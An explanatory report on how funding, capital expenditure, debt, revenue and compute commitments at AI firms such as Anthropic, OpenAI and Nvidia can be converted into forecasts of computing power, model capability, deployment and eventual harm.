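# Investment in AI firms as a predictor of capability, deployment and risk

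## What a forecast from funding has to connect

Investors, lenders and technology companies put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into artificial intelligence. Forecasters often treat this spending as an early sign of what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them and how much harm will follow. This is reasonable because AI models need large amounts of expensive computing hardware, which someone has to pay for before the model exists. But predicting a better model from funding takes two steps, and predicting harm takes two more.

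Suppose an AI firm raises $10 billion. What a forecaster should expect of its models, their use and their harms two years later depends a good deal on which firm it is. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly that much on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's money, hardware and models. For a young firm with no other income, $10 billion might be the whole budget for years. It is also small compared with the industry's spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion of capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, for the year by the hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that run the largest cloud data centres.

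For any firm, a forecast of harm from funding depends on the same four links. The money has to buy computing power, the computing power has to produce capability, the capability has to lead to deployment (people using the system), and deployment has to cause harm.

### What the money pays for

Computing is the largest cost. *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that it took more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. Firms can buy chips or rent them, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Staff are the next largest cost. Epoch AI's figures for part of 2025 put staff at roughly 15% of expenses at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they went public. Those accounts have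 no separate line for data. Part of the cost of data is paying people to clean and label examples, and part is computing, because developers now generate some of their training data with other models.

The computing bill covers both training, which produces a model, and inference, which is the use of the trained model. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first expose a model to an enormous amount of text, images or sound, adjusting its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. This pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Inference happens each time someone runs the finished model, for example to write a travel plan. The developer pays for training before the model has any customers, whereas inference costs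 grow with use. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that ten times the use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, which is unusual for software.

Spending on developing models and spending on running them overlap. Researchers run models too, and newer "reasoning" models use more inference to work through a problem in steps, so extra computing at the time of use can improve the answers. Most research spending does not go on the training run that produces the finished model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts that run at about 10% of research computing costs at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware,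 2026), serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took about two thirds.

Forecasting capability also requires a way to measure it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, such as graduate-level science questions, with a scoring rule. A single benchmark quickly stops being useful for comparing the best models, because they all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks, 41 in Epoch AI's current description, into one scale. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several of them, and a model gets a higher ECI score by doing well on the harder ones.

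Epoch AI fixed the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete, measured by the time a human professional would need. Developers can raise a model's score by tuning it to do well on popular tests, and a model that is excellent in one narrow field may score low. Despite these weaknesses, the index gives a usable definition of a "frontier model" as one at or near the best general capability available at the time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

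### The four links and how long each takes

The delay between spending money and getting computing power varies widely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates almost no delay for small rentals, about half a year for buying chips in bulk, one to two years for constructing a data centre, and two to three years for a very large one. Rentals with almost no delay are available only up to around $30 million, so a firm spending $10 billion should expect a delay. Anthropic describes buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from breaking ground to one gigawatt of power ranges from 1 to 3.6 years.

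A firm may also leave the money unspent. The blogger thezvi calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion on hand. The money may also arrive in installments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a loan for chips that Anthropic leases. The lenders pay it out in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. News of money raised can therefore come well before any change in how much computing a firm can do.

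Turning computing power into capability takes research, which can fail. More computing has generally meant better models, but a firm can spend it on unsuccessful experiments or divert it to serving paying customers. Bengio and colleagues add that technical limits or energy shortages could hold capability back despite large investments, and find little agreement among experts on how likely that is. Conversely, algorithmic progress, meaning methods that produce a better model from the same training compute, can improve a firm's models even if it has raised no money. Denain and Wu match each period of research spending to models released one quarter later, reasoning that firms spend the money several months before release. Including the experiments that come before a final training run, about six months to a year seems a fair guess for the lag between computing power and capability.

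Deployment can follow within days if the developer already has an app and customers. The most common obstacle at present is a lack of chips to run the model on. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available computing, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) made the same point about the whole industry in April, in a year of record capital expenditure. Providers respond by limiting usage. Another obstacle is that a model can do well on benchmarks but disappoint at work. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Use also depends on factors outside developers' control. In early 2026, more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa,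 Asia and Latin America, even though the same models were available in many of these places.

The step from deployment to harm is the hardest to time. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as those on jobs, and these take different lengths of time to appear. A fraudster can misuse a model in the week of its release, while effects on employment may take years to show and longer to separate from other influences on employment. There is little systematic data on how common even well-documented harms such as scams are. Harm also need not grow in proportion to use. Safeguards can reduce the number of incidents (recorded events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm) per unit of use, and a shift of users towards riskier tasks can raise it. Some harm may occur without public deployment, because developers run their most advanced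 systems internally, where outsiders see little of them.

Given these times, two years looks short. If the firm spends its $10 billion on capacity that becomes available within a year, it can plausibly train and release a new generation of models within the two years, and there may already be reports of misuse. If it instead uses the money to build its own very large data centre, the site may still be under construction after two years, and the spending may have changed little about its models.

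Uncertainty also grows with each step in the chain. Suppose each of the four conversions is typically off by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the final forecast of harm will typically be off by a factor of 2^√4, which is 4. If all four err in the same direction, it will be off by 2⁴, or 16. A forecaster may therefore be fairly confident about a firm's computing power in two years but able to say very little about the damage its models will do.

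### Correlation, prediction and cause

People who argue from funding often fail to distinguish between three claims. The first is that funding correlates with progress. This is easy to show but of little use by itself, since any two quantities that rise every year will correlate.

If funding helps to predict progress, a forecaster who knows the funding should do better than one who does not. Someone who extends the ECI trend, without using any funding data, expects the frontier to rise by about 28 points in two years. News of a $10 billion funding round has predictive value only if it improves on that forecast.

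The causal claim is different again. Funding causes progress if the progress would have been smaller, or would have come later, without the money.

Funding can predict capability without causing it. For example, investors might put in $10 billion because a private demonstration of an unreleased model impressed them. If the model came out three months later and led the rankings, the funding round would have been a useful hint, but the firm would have paid for the training before the money arrived. This is reverse causation, in which capability gains attract the money. Anthropic's recent history shows some signs of money both following and preceding success. Epoch AI describes the company as securing more computing in response to fast-growing demand for its models. But lenders arranged much of the debt for its new data centres and chips in early 2026, before its revenue jumped.

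Funding can also cause progress without helping much to predict which firms make it. If every serious developer can raise $10 billion and none could compete without it, knowing that a particular firm has the money barely helps a forecaster predict whether that firm will lead.

### The industry total and the single firm

For this reason, funding may be a good guide to the industry but a poor guide to any one firm in it. Individual firms' failures partly offset each other across the industry. For example, a developer that is wasting its chips can rent them to a rival, so the computing still gets done. SpaceX, which builds data centres for its own AI models, now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. A forecaster who attributed all of SpaceX's capital expenditure to its own models would therefore overrate those models and underrate its customers' models.

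Knowledge also leaks between firms. Competitors learn from publications and rumours, or train on the output of a leading model, and may need to spend much less to match its capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on the ECI. It is less certain how much followers save. If they can skip costly exploration, a larger share of their research computing should go to final training runs. Denain and Wu found this at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and they call the evidence inconclusive because their sample has only three companies.

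The industry total is an imperfect basis for a forecast because much of the money never reaches frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Large parts of the computing that Google and Meta own serve cloud customers or recommend posts and videos. Forecasters also have little data to work with, since they can observe only one industry with a few years of rapid growth.

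### Who needs the forecast

Regulators have to decide when to act. Bengio and colleagues write that rules introduced too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. The industry total matters most to regulators, because a dangerous capability is a public problem whichever firm reaches it first. A regulator considering limits on money or chips to slow progress also needs the causal claim to be true, because showing that investment predicts progress would not be enough to justify the policy.

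Safety planners in AI firms and government institutes decide which tests and safeguards to prepare and by when. A rough forecast of capability is good enough for them if it errs on the early side, because having a safeguard ready six months too soon is a much smaller problem than having it six months late.

An insurer setting a premium for the coming year cares mostly about how much its clients will use AI and how many incidents to expect per unit of use. If funding predicts claims, the insurer doesn't need to know why, as long as it knows the relation will hold until the policy expires.

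Investors have to choose between firms, and funding is likely to be least informative about how firms differ. They also have to decide how much to invest at a time. Epoch AI expects them to scale up in stages and check the returns from each stage before paying for the next. But data centres take two or three years to build, so investors may have to commit to the next stage before the last has earned anything.

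## Deciding which money to count

A forecaster needs a dollar figure before converting money into computing power. Published figures for the AI industry range from tens of billions of dollars to more than a trillion, largely because they measure different things. Six measures appear regularly in forecasts.

| Measure | What it counts | When it appears | What it helps to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
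| Venture rounds | Money that private firms raise, mostly by selling shares | Within days for large rounds; after year-end for totals | How much computing young firms can buy |
| Valuation | Price per share times number of shares | At each round; daily once the shares trade | How easily a firm can raise more |
| Hyperscaler capex | Purchases of property and equipment | Every quarter, some weeks after it ends | The industry's computing power over the next two years or so |
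| Debt | Loans, bonds and some leases | At signing, or later in company accounts | Particular sites and chips; financial fragility |
| Customer revenue | Sales to users | Every quarter for listed firms; irregularly for private ones | Deployment; ability to pay for computing |
| Commitments | Promises to spend or invest later | In announcements and company accounts | Computing power in later years; financial fragility |

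### What the figures include

Venture capital goes to private firms with high growth potential. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts the 2025 total for AI firms at $258.7 billion, or 61% of the $427.1 billion of venture capital invested in all firms. The OECD takes the deals from the data company Preqin and identifies AI firms by industry category and by keywords in their descriptions. The total excludes what public companies and governments spend on AI internally. It may still change, because Preqin adds deals retroactively, especially small ones.

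This total is a weak guide to frontier models. It was almost as high in 2021, at $257.3 billion, and then fell by half by 2023, although OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. Much of the money goes to other kinds of firms. The OECD assigns only $35.3 billion of the 2025 total to generative AI firms, and $109.3 billion to IT infrastructure and hosting. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) quotes a press report of a single OpenAI round that was to bring in $40 billion during 2025. That is more than the OECD's figure for all of generative AI, so the OECD presumably classifies some leading developers under another category. The series will also exclude Anthropic's future share sales, because the company listed on a stock exchange in November 2026 and venture capital covers only private firms.

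Most of a firm's valuation is not money it has received. If investors pay $10 billion for a tenth of a firm, its "post-money" valuation is $100 billion, but it gets only $10 billion to spend. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to around $350 billion two months later, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Valuations also depend on whether stock options and restricted stock are counted. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) values the company at about $1.5 trillion with them and about $1.1 trillion without.

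Hyperscaler capex is the most useful single figure for the industry's computing power, because it covers purchases that companies have already made. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) added up spending on property and equipment in the latest quarterly accounts of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The total was $230.4 billion, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. These five companies' capex for one quarter was close to a whole year of AI venture capital. But the figure is too broad, because it includes spending on property such as offices and Amazon's warehouses.

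Debt is harder to add up, partly because borrowers often place it in separate companies. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors found about $35 billion of debt in a vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a chip company, guarantees $29 billion of it. The details were spread across four other companies' filings. A forecaster who looked only for Anthropic's own borrowing would have missed this debt.

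Revenue figures for fast-growing firms are often "run rates", which extrapolate a recent period to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's near $50 billion. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) gives Anthropic's actual revenue for the first nine months of the year as $33.2 billion. Both Anthropic figures are correct, but a forecaster who compares one firm's run rate with another's yearly revenue will badly misjudge their relative size.

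The largest headline figures are commitments. OpenAI's came to $1.4 trillion in late 2025, and Anthropic's to about $895 billion a year later. Suppliers' commitments get less attention but may be more useful. Nvidia has to reserve memory and manufacturing capacity before it can build chips, so its purchase commitments indicate how many chips it expects to sell. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that these commitments rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, with $203 billion due in the financial year that ends in January 2028. However, Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements before placing firm orders, according to its accounts for the quarter to July (Nvidia, 2026).

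### Why the totals overlap

Adding these figures together would greatly overstate total investment in AI, because the same dollar appears in several of them. If Meta borrows a dollar and spends it on a data centre, the dollar counts once as debt and once as capex. This happens on a large scale. In the latest quarter, the five companies' capex exceeded their operating cash flow by $31.8 billion, and they covered the difference from reserves or by raising money.

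Adding chip sales to capex counts much of the same money twice, because the seller's revenue is the buyer's capex. Nvidia's revenue from hyperscale customers was $60.1 billion in its latest quarter, about 25% of the five companies' capex. The reporting periods don't line up exactly, and Nvidia may count more than these five companies as hyperscale customers, but most of that money must already be in the capex figure.

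The same money can also be counted twice when it is announced at different times. The investor GIC (2026) announced that Anthropic's funding round of May 2026 included $15 billion that hyperscalers had previously committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon. Anyone who recorded both the earlier commitments and the full round counted that $15 billion twice. Some of the figures also cover different periods, since capex is reported for one quarter, a valuation applies to one day, and Anthropic's commitments extend to 2045.

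### From announcement to spending

A company usually announces a plan to invest, signs a contract and pays the money, often in instalments, before the recipient can spend it. Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI shows how much the headline amount can shrink between these stages.

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in ten instalments of $10 billion. OpenAI would deploy up to 10 gigawatts of computing capacity and buy millions of Nvidia's chips, as Kumar describes in *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment*. That November Nvidia still listed the partnership, for "at least 10 gigawatts", among its quarterly highlights, but the companies never signed a contract for it. By January 2026 the plan was effectively on hold, and in February the Financial Times reported that an investment of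 up to $30 billion in OpenAI's shares would replace it.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, confirmed in March that the company would probably never invest the full $100 billion, because OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market. According to Money.bg's *Nvidia имаше ангажимент за $100 милиарда към OpenAI. Ето как се измъкна* (2026), the smaller deal did not oblige OpenAI to buy Nvidia's products. The investment had therefore shrunk by 70% and was no longer tied to any particular quantity of computing.

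Nvidia's accounts give a rough limit on how much of its $30 billion investment in OpenAI it had paid. Its net additions to stakes in all private companies came to $17.9 billion in the quarter to 26 April (Nvidia, 2026), so it had probably not paid OpenAI in full by then. The figure for the half-year to July was $31 billion, which would just cover the OpenAI investment if almost nothing had gone to other private firms. Nvidia had also promised, subject to conditions, to invest a further $25 billion in AI developers and other private companies.

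Another Nvidia promise to OpenAI also shrank before it was signed. In August, *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reported that a planned guarantee had fallen from $250 billion to under $120 billion. The guarantees Nvidia signed that month are capped at $105 billion. They cover part of OpenAI's rent and power payments at a data-centre campus in Ohio, and Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults. Each generally takes effect when the lease for that phase of the site begins. According to *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), the first 800 megawatts are expected by 2028.

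By late 2026, the original $100 billion had become a share purchase of up to $30 billion and a $105 billion guarantee that had yet to take effect. If OpenAI always pays its rent, Nvidia will never spend any of the $105 billion. The guarantee may still matter a good deal for computing power, because it helps OpenAI secure sites that landlords might otherwise refuse to build for it. One deal is not enough to show how much forecasters should usually discount an announcement, but it gives them good reason to check which stage the money has reached.

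Counting only signed contracts is also useful when the news is bad. In March 2026 many people read that Oracle and OpenAI had "canceled" their data centre in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate building programme. Tom's Hardware reported in *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) that they had dropped only a 600-megawatt expansion, whose lease they had never finalised. Construction of the 1.2 gigawatts they had committed to was continuing. A forecaster using this rule would not have counted the expansion, and so would not have needed to lower their total.

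### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy from that supplier. Suppose a chipmaker invests $1 in an AI developer. The developer pays the dollar to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends it on chips from the chipmaker. The developer has raised $1 of funding, the cloud company reports $1 of capex and the chipmaker reports $1 of revenue. Adding these up gives $3, although all three figures count the same dollar.

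An analyst can remove the excess by treating the three companies as one group and crossing out every payment between them. Nothing is left, because nobody outside the group has put in any money. The developer can still train models on the chips, so a forecast of computing power should count their $1 value, while an estimate of how much outsiders are willing to pay for AI should count zero.

Real cases are only partly circular. Suppose a pension fund invests $1 in the developer alongside the chipmaker's $1. The developer spends the $2 on computing, and the cloud company buys $2 worth of chips. Funding, capex and chip revenue are $2 each, or $6 in total. After netting, $2 worth of chips and $1 of outside money remain, so the chipmaker has financed half of the purchase. That share matters because if the chipmaker stops investing, the developer can afford only half as much computing.

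Anthropic made a deal of this kind in November 2025. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (Fortune, *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand*, 2025). The two investments could fund at most half of the purchase. Critics worried that such deals made demand for AI look greater than it was. This now seems less of a concern for Anthropic, because customers paid it almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its computing cost about $10 billion.

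Suppliers can support their own sales without buying shares, through agreements that no tally of funding rounds would include. Nvidia has agreed to rent $36 billion of computing capacity from cloud companies that buy its equipment. Its obligation falls as other customers take up that capacity. If they don't, Nvidia will be paying to use chips that it has already counted as sales.

### What Anthropic's filing added

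Before October 2026, outsiders had to piece together Anthropic's finances from announcements, leaks and other companies' filings. That month Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must give investors before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Auditors check the full-year accounts in a prospectus but usually not the quarterly figures, though the company is legally liable for both.

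Press reports of Anthropic's revenue were roughly right. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025) gave two estimates for 2025, $4.2 billion and $7 billion. The actual figure was $4.58 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). For the second quarter of 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* collected leaked projections of $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit. Actual revenue was about $11.5 billion, and operating profit was $974 million.

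Profit figures depended much more on definitions. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic had an "adjusted" operating profit of 11% of revenue in the third quarter. Companies choose which costs to leave out of an adjusted figure. Under standard accounting rules, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter.

The net loss was even more misleading. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge that used no cash. The operating loss was only $693 million. The charge arose because some investors held notes they could convert into shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and can convert the loan into a fixed number of shares. If those shares rise in value to $3 billion, the firm owes the investor something worth $2 billion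 more than before and must record a $2 billion loss.

A rising valuation can therefore make a successful firm appear to be collapsing while increasing its shareholders' reported profits. When Anthropic's valuation rose in 2025, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in a single quarter, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Neither the loss nor the gain affected how much computing anyone could buy.

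The filing added the most new information on computing commitments. In early September, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) found just over $180 billion of these commitments in Anthropic's own announcements. Later that month, Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reported $518 billion from a draft of the prospectus, and the amended version in November gave about $895 billion. A forecaster who relied on the announcements would have missed four fifths of that total.

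According to the filing, about $70 billion falls due within twelve months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and roughly another $450 billion by 2045, so only about 8% of the headline figure is spending for the coming year. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) lists $114.5 billion for Google Cloud, $110 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX, together less than half of the total.

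Some of this money may never be spent. Many of the contracts are non-cancellable, but others depend on how much capacity the supplier delivers. SpaceX's prospectus, which capefearadvisors examined, described an agreement with Anthropic at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. The agreement was worth up to $45 billion, but at any time the companies were committed to only about $3.75 billion. Anthropic also warned that if its partners lose their financing, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

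### Choosing the measure

A forecast of capability should count money spent on computing, and count it only once. For the industry, this means hyperscaler capex, with Nvidia's purchase commitments as a guide to the following year or two. For a single firm, it means the firm's own computing costs plus the commitments that fall due within the forecast period, except those that either side can easily cancel. A new funding round matters if it pays for computing that the firm could not otherwise afford, and only the money the firm receives counts. For example, Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, but about $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders selling their own shares.

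Revenue is the first measure to use for deployment, preferably revenue the firm has already earned, because customers mostly pay for what they use. Run rates help to spot recent changes. Funding and commitments indicate only how much use the firm is preparing for.

Comparing the payments that fall due with the money available to meet them helps show how financially fragile a firm is. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. The IPO and a private share sale at the same price should add about $105 billion, bringing the total to nearly $240 billion. If its revenue merely stayed at October's rate until the end of 2030, it would take in about another $340 billion. Costs other than computing, at the third quarter's level, would use up about $130 billion. That leaves roughly $450 billion, about the same as the commitments due by then.

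This crude estimate ignores taxes and any computing that Anthropic buys outside those commitments. But it suggests that the company could pay its bills without much further growth, and that it has little room for a fall in revenue. If revenue did fall, Anthropic would have to raise the difference from investors, and its valuation would determine how much of the company they would want in return. That valuation can change quickly. In October 2026, some investors cut it from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

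## Converting money into computing power

Once a forecaster has settled on a dollar figure, one formula converts it into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a firm can use to train a model:

operations = dollars × share spent on chips ÷ price per H100-equivalent × peak speed × utilisation × running time

The first three terms give the number of H100-equivalents the money buys. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Peak speed is the number of operations an H100 could perform per second if it never had to wait for data, about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for the 16-bit numbers developers often use in training. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, and running time is in seconds.

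For example, 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, might run at 35% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. They would perform 100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ operations, or about 3 × 10²⁶.

### What $10 billion buys

Suppose a firm spends $10 billion on its own data centre. Epoch AI estimated a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or about two thirds, goes on computing hardware. That hardware includes servers and network equipment as well as chips. If chips make up three quarters of the hardware cost, which is an assumption, then about half of the $10 billion goes on chips.

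The amount of computing power a dollar buys depends on the chip's generation. According to Epoch AI, an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, while Nvidia's newer GB300 gave 2.33 times as much performance per dollar. The average price across all AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025, the latest with complete data, works out at about $11,300 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $5 billion buys about 440,000 H100-equivalents. At 35% utilisation, they could perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, or 4.8 × 10²⁷ in a year.

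A site's electric power gives a second estimate of its chip count. In a later model, Epoch AI put the capital cost of a gigawatt at $38 billion, so $10 billion would pay for about 0.26 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At the same ratio, the $10 billion site would hold about 240,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's fleet includes older chips, so a new site should hold more than this, but the comparison suggests that 440,000 may be somewhat too high.

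Some firms get much more computing power per dollar than others. Google's TPU v6e chip cost the company only about $4,400 per H100-equivalent, because Google designs the chip itself and pays its manufacturing partners less than Nvidia charges its customers. An outside buyer would pay more. A forecaster who applies one price to every firm will therefore underestimate how much computing power Google gets from its capital expenditure.

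### Owning and renting

The five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. The formula is simpler for renters because the rent already covers the building, electricity and network. Dividing the budget by the hourly price per chip gives the number of chip-hours.

World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reported in August that renting an H100 cost nearly $3 an hour, up from just under $2 at the start of the year. Nvidia's newer B200 cost about $5.50 to $5.80. Since a B200 is a bit more than twice as fast, it cost around $2.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. At $3 an hour, $10 billion rents 3.3 billion hours, or about 380,000 H100-equivalents for a year, which could perform 4.2 × 10²⁷ operations at 35% utilisation.

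This is close to what the owned data centre could do in its first year, but the owner would still have the chips afterwards. To compare owning with renting fairly, a forecaster has to spread the purchase price over the years the equipment will last. Epoch AI did this for a one-gigawatt site and got a total cost of about $8.5 billion a year. That cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

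If a gigawatt holds as many H100-equivalents as it did at OpenAI, the owner pays roughly $1 per H100-equivalent hour. A renter at the August price paid about three times as much. In return, the renter gets capacity sooner and can leave when the contract ends.

Long contracts limit that freedom. Anthropic, for example, owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, as Tom's Hardware found. But long contracts cost less per hour. Anthropic secured $5 billion of computing through short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026 and described it as significantly more expensive than its multi-year deals, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). That $5 billion equaled about half of its computing bill for the quarter. A forecaster should check how a firm bought its capacity before converting its spending into chips,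 since a rising bill may partly reflect higher prices.

Some arrangements fall between owning and renting. Roughly $35 billion of debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Five companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres for Anthropic to use, Epoch AI reports. Together, the two debts come to at most $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the cost of a typical hyperscaler-owned site. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

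### Why the capacity arrives late

The running time in the formula begins only when the chips are working. According to Epoch AI, companies take about 2.1 years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre. Epoch AI measures from when satellite images or permits show that construction has begun to when the site first reaches one gigawatt. The full delay is often longer because this leaves out the earlier search for land and power. By default, Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the building and installing and connecting the servers takes 150 days after the roof is finished. These dates are approximate because images and permits arrive irregularly.

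Getting power to a data centre may take longer than building it. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) estimates that the shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most US markets, but cites an average national wait of four years for power. Developers can sometimes avoid the wait by generating their own electricity. For OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Abilene, the developer Crusoe applied to build a 360-megawatt power plant and got its permit six days later. It chose turbines derived from jet engines because buyers of larger, more common gas turbines faced waits of up to seven years, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Local politics can also stop a project. Lordstown, where OpenAI has a site, has banned future data centres (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*).

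Even chips that a company has already bought take time to come into use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips start running one to two quarters after they are sold. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but only 12 to 16 million of these were probably running. Counting all the chips sold as working capacity would have overstated that capacity by 25% to 67%.

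Chip production also takes time to expand. An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of fast memory and "advanced packaging", which places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the processor and the memory. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor manufacturing. AI firms can therefore get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and other products, but for more packaging and memory they have to wait for new factories. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

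When supply is fixed, more money mainly raises prices. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that rental prices rose by 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200 between January and October 2026. These figures come from a different data provider than the August prices, and the two differ on how fast the B200 rose, so any single rental price is uncertain. In China, some customers could not rent chips at all. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a customer who offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server in September and found none available, though a batch had just rented for 85,000 yuan.

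The formula is therefore more reliable for one firm than for the whole industry. A firm that doubles its budget can usually take capacity from others, but if every firm does so, total computing power may hardly change for months. Supply does sometimes grow quickly. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

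### Where the growth in training compute comes from

The compute used to train frontier models has grown rapidly, mostly because developers have spent more on them. The main growth rates cover different periods.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Cost of the final training run | 3.5× | Since 2020 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | Since 2023 |
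| Length of training runs | 1.4× | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |

If each year developers spend 3.5 times as much and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance, training compute should grow about 5.2 times a year (3.5 × 1.49), close to the measured 5×. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better chips for the rest.

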